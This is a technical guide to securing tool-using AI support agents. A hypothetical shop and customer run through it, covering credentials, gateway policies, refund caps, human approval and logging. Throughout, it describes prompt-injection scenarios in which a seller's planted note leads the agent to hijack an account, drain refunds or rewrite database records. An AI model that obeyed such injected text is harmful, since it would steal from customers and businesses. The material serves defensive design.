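In his next note, the seller tells the agent to change Ana's email address to one he controls and then "refresh" her login. The agent calls change_email and send_reset_link, in that order. The link goes to the seller, who sets a new password and takes over the account.

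None of the controls so far reliably stops him. The agent legitimately has both functions, Ana has the right to use both, and both calls run under her token. An approved list doesn't work for the first call, because change_email is meant to enter an address the shop doesn't have yet. The second call has no suspicious argument.

A rule about the order of calls could catch this, such as one that refuses a reset link for seven days after a change of address. AgentCore can express some of these rules. In a sample from AWS, the gateway permits a transfer to an account only if the agent has looked up that account's balance within the past hour. But a manipulated agent can look up the seller's account and then pay it, so the rule adds protection only if the lookup works solely for approved accounts.

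A rule at the gateway would also miss a reset request made outside the agent. The seller needs the agent only to change the address on Ana's account. He can then request the reset link himself through the website's "forgot your password?" form, which bypasses the agent's gateway. The account service should therefore enforce the rule. It should record when the address last changed and apply the delay to every reset, whatever its source.

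The shop can do even better by making change_email safe on its own. The account service could send a confirmation link to the old address and keep that address on the account until Ana opens the link. The seller can't complete the first step, so the shop has no dangerous sequence to detect. Customers who have lost access to their old mailbox would need help from staff, which is a reasonable trade-off for preventing account theft.

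### Why sequences are hard to police

The shop could fix this sequence because somebody had thought of it. With the two new functions, the agent has six, which makes 36 ordered pairs of calls and 216 sequences of three. A company with 40 functions has 1,600 pairs and 64,000 sequences of three, most of them harmless, and nobody will review them all.

Attackers can get past checks on individual calls by chaining calls that are each harmless on their own. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites STAC, a set of such attacks with a reported success rate above 90%.

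Several new systems check a call against the ones before it. *Sapien* (2026) allows a call only if the complete history, with the new call added, fits a pattern the policy permits. The pattern can carry values from one step to the next, for instance to require that a message go to the same person the agent looked up earlier. The policy describes the permitted sequences instead of listing the bad ones. This works well for a routine procedure, but support chats are much less predictable, since a customer may raise three unrelated problems in any order.

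Systems that name forbidden combinations depend on a complete list. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), four failures (22%) occurred because a harmful pair of tools was missing from the policy. *Agenra* (2026), which also tracks earlier calls, uses mathematical proofs to establish that its core works correctly, but according to its documentation, the monitor can't enforce a requirement nobody wrote down.

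*Formal Runtime Verification* found that existing benchmarks mostly lack approvals, timestamps and changes of state. On these benchmarks, the paper's sequence rules only sort actions by risk, and a list of keywords would reach the same verdicts. A good score is therefore poor evidence that a system would catch the attack on Ana's password.

The survey reaches a similar conclusion about information that an agent combines from several sources. An assistant might use a person's calendar, location and contacts to infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. The survey rated ten families of security mechanisms on seven requirements. Limiting this kind of accumulation was the only requirement on which no family scored better than partial. Bedrock Agents, which the survey assessed separately, didn't cover it. The ratings are the judgement of two of the survey's authors and apply to the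 89 sources they reviewed, so newer systems may do better. But a program still can't easily calculate how much someone could infer from several answers that are each permitted.

### Adding up the refunds

Money is easier to limit because a database can add up payments, but a check that considers each call separately can't limit the total. The Cedar rule above blocks a refund of 201 euros but allows any number of 200-euro refunds. Fifty of those would cost the shop 10,000 euros if nothing else stopped them.

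Suppose the payment service also allows only one refund per order. Ana has four orders, so the most that a manipulated agent can pay out on her account is

4 orders × 1 refund × 200 euros = 800 euros.

The earlier figure of 140 euros assumed a typical refund of 35 euros, whereas this one holds regardless of the refund amounts the model submits. It depends on the ownership check, and on the payment service recording each refund so that two simultaneous calls cannot both count as the first.

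The shop has to decide whether a failed attempt counts as a refund. Agenra deducts an attempt from the quota even if the tool fails, because the monitor may not receive the outcome. This prevents an attacker from using unclear failures to get extra attempts. But if the payment service is down when Ana asks for her 35 euros, she has used up her only refund without receiving anything. The payment service records whether it has paid, so it's the better place to keep the count. A customer with a valid second claim on the same order would still have to ask staff.

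A limit on each account also does little against an attack on many accounts. If the seller puts his note in parcels to 200 customers like Ana, the combined limit is 160,000 euros. The refunds can only go back to the customers, so he gains nothing, but the shop still loses the money. The cap of 2,000 euros a day on all the agent's refunds would contain that loss. It would also let him shut down refunds for everyone, because ten manipulated refunds of 200 euros use up the day's allowance.

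## Choosing for each function

A developer has to choose which identity each function runs under and where it executes. Each of the four combinations has a proper use and a common mistake.

| | Platform execution | Application execution |
|---|---|---|
| Service role | Good for searching the public catalogue. Typical mistake: one role that covers every function | Good for paying a claim after a manager has approved it. Typical mistake: an administrator key, because the call "stays on our own server" |
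| Delegated user credential | Good for reading the signed-in customer's orders. Typical mistake: starting the session under the application's own credentials, which leaves the platform with no user token to exchange | Good for refunding the customer's own order. Typical mistake: taking the customer number from the model's arguments |

Settling the identity first makes sense because it affects a call's reach much more than the place of execution does. If the data or money belongs to one customer, the call should run with that customer's rights. If the data is public or concerns only the shop's own operations, a narrow service role is enough. The place of execution then depends on more practical questions.

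| Question | Favours the platform | Favours the application |
|---|---|---|
| Is the user present? | no, the work runs on a schedule | yes, and the application has the login |
| Can the platform reach the backend? | yes, directly or through a Lambda function | no, but the application already can |
| Who may hold the secret? | the platform may | only the shop may |
| Does the application already enforce the rule? | no, or several applications need the same rule | yes, in code that works |
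| How long may approval take? | seconds or a few minutes | hours or days |
| What do extra round trips cost? | a lot, because the agent makes dozens of small calls | little, because it makes one or two |
| Who can reconstruct the action? | the platform's record is enough | the shop needs its own record of the login and the outcome |

Whether the user is present affects where to run a function, because someone has to keep the application running. H Company, which offers a hosted agent platform, notes that the functions it hands back to the developer's program run only while that program is waiting on the session. This works while Ana is chatting, but a job at three in the morning would stall if the shop's server were restarting.

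### Networks, rules and returned data

*Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (Poccia, 2024) gives four reasons to hand a call back, and the first is network access. An existing application may already have the connection and login for an internal system, while a new Lambda function would need both. This is a weak reason for a shop on AWS, because AWS lets a Lambda function reach resources in a private network without opening the whole network. It is a strong reason if the order system runs on a machine in the shop's warehouse that only the website can contact.

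Existing rules matter more, because a second copy of a rule can fall out of date. Suppose the website's code accepts returns for 30 days, and a developer copies that limit into a rule at the gateway. If the shop cuts the period to 14 days and someone updates only the website, the agent keeps granting refunds that the website refuses. Application execution avoids the second copy if the agent's function calls the same code as the website. The shop could also move the rule into the payment service, where it would apply to both the website and the agent.

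Even when the application executes a function, the platform receives the result. OpenAI's Agents API supports data residency only in the United States and doesn't offer Zero Data Retention. Running the sandbox on the customer's own machines doesn't change either limit. A European shop may therefore care more about what get_order returns than about where it runs. Microsoft advises developers to return only the data the model needs, and never keys or tokens. For a question about a broken lamp, get_order would return the item, the price and the delivery date, but not Ana's phone number.

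### The price of a round trip

The guides to handing back calls from AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI give no measured delay, and neither does HKU SPACE's *Innovate business logic by implementing return of control in Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a repost of an AWS article. The repost recommends keeping actions short and caching data the agent needs often, because actions run one after another.

If each hand-back adds roughly 100 milliseconds of network time, Ana's refund would take about a tenth of a second longer, which she won't notice, but an agent that looks up 50 orders one at a time would take about 5 seconds longer. The real difference is probably smaller, since a call that the platform runs also has to travel to a gateway, a function and a backend. The model processes the result either way, so token use should be about the same.

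Round trips are therefore a reason to let the platform run frequent small lookups. They are a poor reason to give it the refund.

### Waiting for a person

Approval can take far longer than any network trip, and the platforms do publish limits that apply here. The AgentCore figures below come from AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the Lambda figure from Poccia, and the Foundry figure from Microsoft. Microsoft's Foundry service also hands function calls back to the application.

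| What has to finish | Documented limit |
|---|---|
| One run of a Lambda function | 15 minutes |
| One call through an AgentCore gateway | 15 minutes, adjustable |
| One synchronous request to AgentCore | 15 minutes |
| One streamed response from AgentCore | 60 minutes |
| One asynchronous AgentCore job | 8 hours |
| One Foundry run, including the functions it hands back | 10 minutes |
| A call handed back by AgentCore, Claude Managed Agents or OpenAI's Agents API | none given |

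Handing a call back to the application doesn't always allow more time. A Foundry run expires 10 minutes after it starts, so an application that waits longer than that for a manager to respond will return its result too late.

A call may have a time limit even where the last row lists none. Anthropic keeps the session's history and saves the state of the sandbox when the session goes idle. With OpenAI's API, an application can fetch the pending calls again after a restart. A wait of two days looks feasible on both, but a developer should test it first.

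AgentCore is harder to judge because AWS doesn't say whether a pending inline call survives the loss of the microVM. AWS says that the harness stores the call in the session, and according to its *Use isolated sessions for agents*, a session stays valid after its microVM stops. By default, though, whatever was in the microVM's memory or on its disk is lost. The microVM stops after 15 idle minutes unless the developer changes the setting, so developers can test whether the call survives by waiting 20 minutes before returning a result.

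They can also raise the idle limit. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* lists a maximum of 8 hours on a microVM and 14 days on Instances, which run on machines in the customer's own account. Keeping a machine reserved for two days until a manager clicks a button seems wasteful, though.

*Streamline Workflows with Amazon Bedrock Agents Return of Control*, from the consulting and training company CloudThat, proposes such a wait for disputed invoices. The application receives the call and starts a workflow in AWS Step Functions, which can pause between steps. After a person decides, the application returns the result under the original identifier. CloudThat says this suits approvals that take hours or days but doesn't mention how long Bedrock keeps the session open. Poccia describes a safer alternative for slow actions, in which the application starts the work in the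 background and the agent continues without waiting.

### Reconstructing what happened

If the platform runs the call, most of the evidence is in central logs, such as the session record Anthropic keeps. AgentCore's gateway also records each policy decision automatically. With OpenAI's API, developers can check saved items and turns to find out which agent ran a command after one agent delegated work to another.

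According to AWS, CloudTrail, its log of requests to AWS services, records a harness run as `InvokeAgentRuntime`. An investigator who searches for `InvokeHarness` will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the agent never ran.

If the application runs the call, the platform has only the result that the application reports. The shop has the rest of the record: who was signed in, which credential the call used and how the payment service responded.

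Deleting a session helps protect Ana's privacy, but it also removes the platform's record of the conversation that led to her refund. The shop should first copy the tool call, its result and the text the model read just before the call, since that text may include the seller's note.

### Five functions

The shop's support agent already has get_order and issue_refund. Suppose the shop also wants a catalogue search, a nightly stock report and compensation payments that a manager has to approve.

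| Function | Identity | Who runs it | Check on the arguments | Remaining reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_catalogue | service role that can read published products | platform | short search text, at most 20 results | what any visitor can read |
| get_order | Ana's delegated token | platform | the order is Ana's | read her 4 orders |
| issue_refund | Ana's delegated token | application | her order, her account, no more than she paid or 200 euros, one refund per order | read and refund her 4 orders, 800 euros at most |
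| stock_report | service role that can read stock levels and save one report | platform, on a schedule | warehouse from a fixed list, destination fixed in the code | read stock levels, replace tonight's report |
| Compensation | Ana's token to file a claim, a service role to pay it | application | her order and one open claim per order, then the approved amount and account | file 4 claims, pay nothing without approval |

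The catalogue search needs no user rights, because anyone can see the products without signing in. Its role should read a database view that contains only published products, or the agent might reveal next month's prices. The search can't reach anything sensitive, but outside sellers write the product descriptions, which gives attackers another way to get text to the model. The other functions have to be safe even after the agent has read a malicious description.

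For get_order, the gateway exchanges Ana's login token, and the order service, which must accept such tokens, checks that the order is hers. The platform can retry the call freely because reading an order twice does no harm. If the shop has only a database and a Lambda function, an interceptor can pass Ana's customer number to the function, which checks ownership. Correct code still limits the call to four orders, but anyone who stole the function's credential could read all 200,000. If the shop already has an application that serves order pages to signed-in customers, it could sensibly run get_order there instead.

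The choice for issue_refund is closer than the table suggests. Application execution suits this shop because the website already has the login, the refund rules and the connection to the payment service. Barking Iguana instead runs a similar refund tool in Lambda under a narrow role, with the application supplying the customer's identity. It would hand the call back to the application only if the tool had to act strictly as the user. If the payment service enforces every check in the table, both designs limit a manipulated chat to the same 800 euros.

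Barking Iguana also has the customer confirm the refund before the money moves. A confirmation would help Ana notice a change of address that she never requested. It is less useful for refunds, which cost the customer nothing.

### A report with nobody signed in

Like the nightly search for lost parcels, the stock report needs a service role, which should be able to read only the stock table and write only the report. The code should specify a fixed destination for the report. If the model could choose an email address, a supplier's note in the stock records could cause it to send the report to a competitor.

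Platforms can start such jobs themselves. OpenAI offers scheduled automations that either open a new session for each run or continue an existing conversation. A new session is better for the stock report, because text from a malicious supplier note won't carry over to the next night's run. The shop should also cap the number of steps. AgentCore's harness allows 75 rounds of reasoning and action per invocation by default, which is more than one report is likely to need.

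If the report contains the same figures every night, the model may not need a tool. An ordinary scheduled program can run the query and give the model the results to summarize. A malicious supplier note could then distort the summary, but it couldn't trigger a tool call.

### A payment that takes two days

Suppose the broken lamp also scorched Ana's table, and she wants 900 euros. That is above the agent's ceiling, so a manager named Jonas has to approve it, which may take two days. The agent doesn't need a function that pays 900 euros. It needs one that files a claim:

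1. The model calls file_claim with the order number and a description of the damage.
2. The application checks that the order is Ana's, saves the claim and immediately returns "claim 5512 is waiting for approval". The tool call is now complete.
3. Jonas opens the claim in the staff system, enters the amount and approves it.
4. A separate program in the application checks that nobody has paid this claim yet, and pays the approved amount to the approved account under its own service role.
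5. The application emails Ana.

The agent's session can expire during these two days without affecting the payment. The shop also doesn't have to store a token for Ana, who never had the right to pay herself compensation. The service role can pay only approved claims, and the claim's record names both Ana and Jonas.

The approval has to cover the exact amount and bank account. If Ana's bank account on file changes before the payment, the program should send the claim back to Jonas, because somebody may have taken over her login. Jonas should also see the order and the photographs from the shop's records next to the model's description, because the seller's note may have influenced that description.

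A manipulated agent can still waste Jonas's time. If the seller's note goes out in 200 parcels to customers with four orders each, the agents could file 800 false claims. At that volume, a manager may start approving claims without reading them, so the shop should limit how many claims the agent can file in a day.

Some tasks have to continue where they stopped. For example, an agent that books a venue after approval may still need to arrange catering in the same run. For such cases, Pydantic, which makes tools for Python developers, supports approvals on AWS Lambda in which the program handling the approval receives a resume token. The saved run continues when the decision arrives. Ana's claim would not benefit from this because the agent has nothing left to do after the payment.

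### The case for each side

AWS argues that server-side tools improve security because they run in a trusted backend rather than on the client. This is a good reason not to run refunds in Ana's browser, but the shop's own server is also a trusted backend, so the argument is weak there.

Uniform enforcement is a better argument for the platform. Suppose the shop has a website, a phone app and a program for its call centre, and all three offer the agent's original four functions. If each application runs its own calls, three teams must write and maintain 12 handlers, and one missing ownership check in the phone app is enough to expose every order. A gateway needs only four rules, one for each function, and applies them to all three applications. The platform also takes over the loop around the model. AWS, which sells a replacement for that loop, says most teams today spend their time building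 a durable version of it.

One argument for using the application is that it already has Ana's login, her orders and the website's rules for what she can do. A gateway has to receive each of these from somewhere else, and each transfer adds a place for a mistake, such as an interceptor that doesn't overwrite the model's value. The shop also keeps its payment credential and depends less on the platform. When AWS closed Bedrock Agents Classic to new customers, a shop that ran its own refunds would have had to translate only the messages around them, and could have kept its checks and credentials.

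Three teams can also share one internal refund service, which gives them uniform rules without giving the platform the credential. This is probably the best arrangement for anything that moves money at a company with several applications and its own engineers. A two-person shop with one website has less to gain and may be safer with a gateway someone else maintains.

### One weak function

Most organizations will end up with a mixed design like the one in the table above. Mixing is sound as long as no backend can also be reached by a less restricted route, such as an old direct connection that bypasses the gateway's rules. Runlayer, which sells software for controlling agents' tools, recommends restricting direct connections, the shell, code interpreters and inline functions wherever they overlap with tools behind the gateway. Runlayer has a commercial interest in routing all calls through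 its product, but the advice applies to any gateway.

A weak function can also defeat a strong one without contacting the strong one's backend. Suppose the shop kept search_orders for convenience, under a role that can write to the order database, and that this database also contains customers' bank account details. Following the seller's note, the model runs one SQL command that assigns order 73310 to Ana and another that replaces her bank account on file with the seller's. The model then calls issue_refund, which checks that the order belongs to Ana, that the account matches the one on file and that the amount is under 200 euros. All three checks pass, so the refund goes to the seller.

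Adding up each function's reach separately would miss this attack, because issue_refund still refunds only Ana's orders, but the attack changed which orders are hers. With one more command the seller could assign her all 200,000, and then only the cap of 2,000 euros a day would limit the loss.

For every check, the developer should therefore list the data it relies on and make sure no function available to the model can change that data. In the shop, the data are the customer number on each order, the price paid, the account on file and the record of earlier refunds. The simplest way to protect all four is to take search_orders away from the support agent. If staff need free-form queries, the shop can give them a separate agent with a read-only role. The stock report should also have its own agent, since customers have no use for it and a note in Ana's parcel shouldn't be able to start it.
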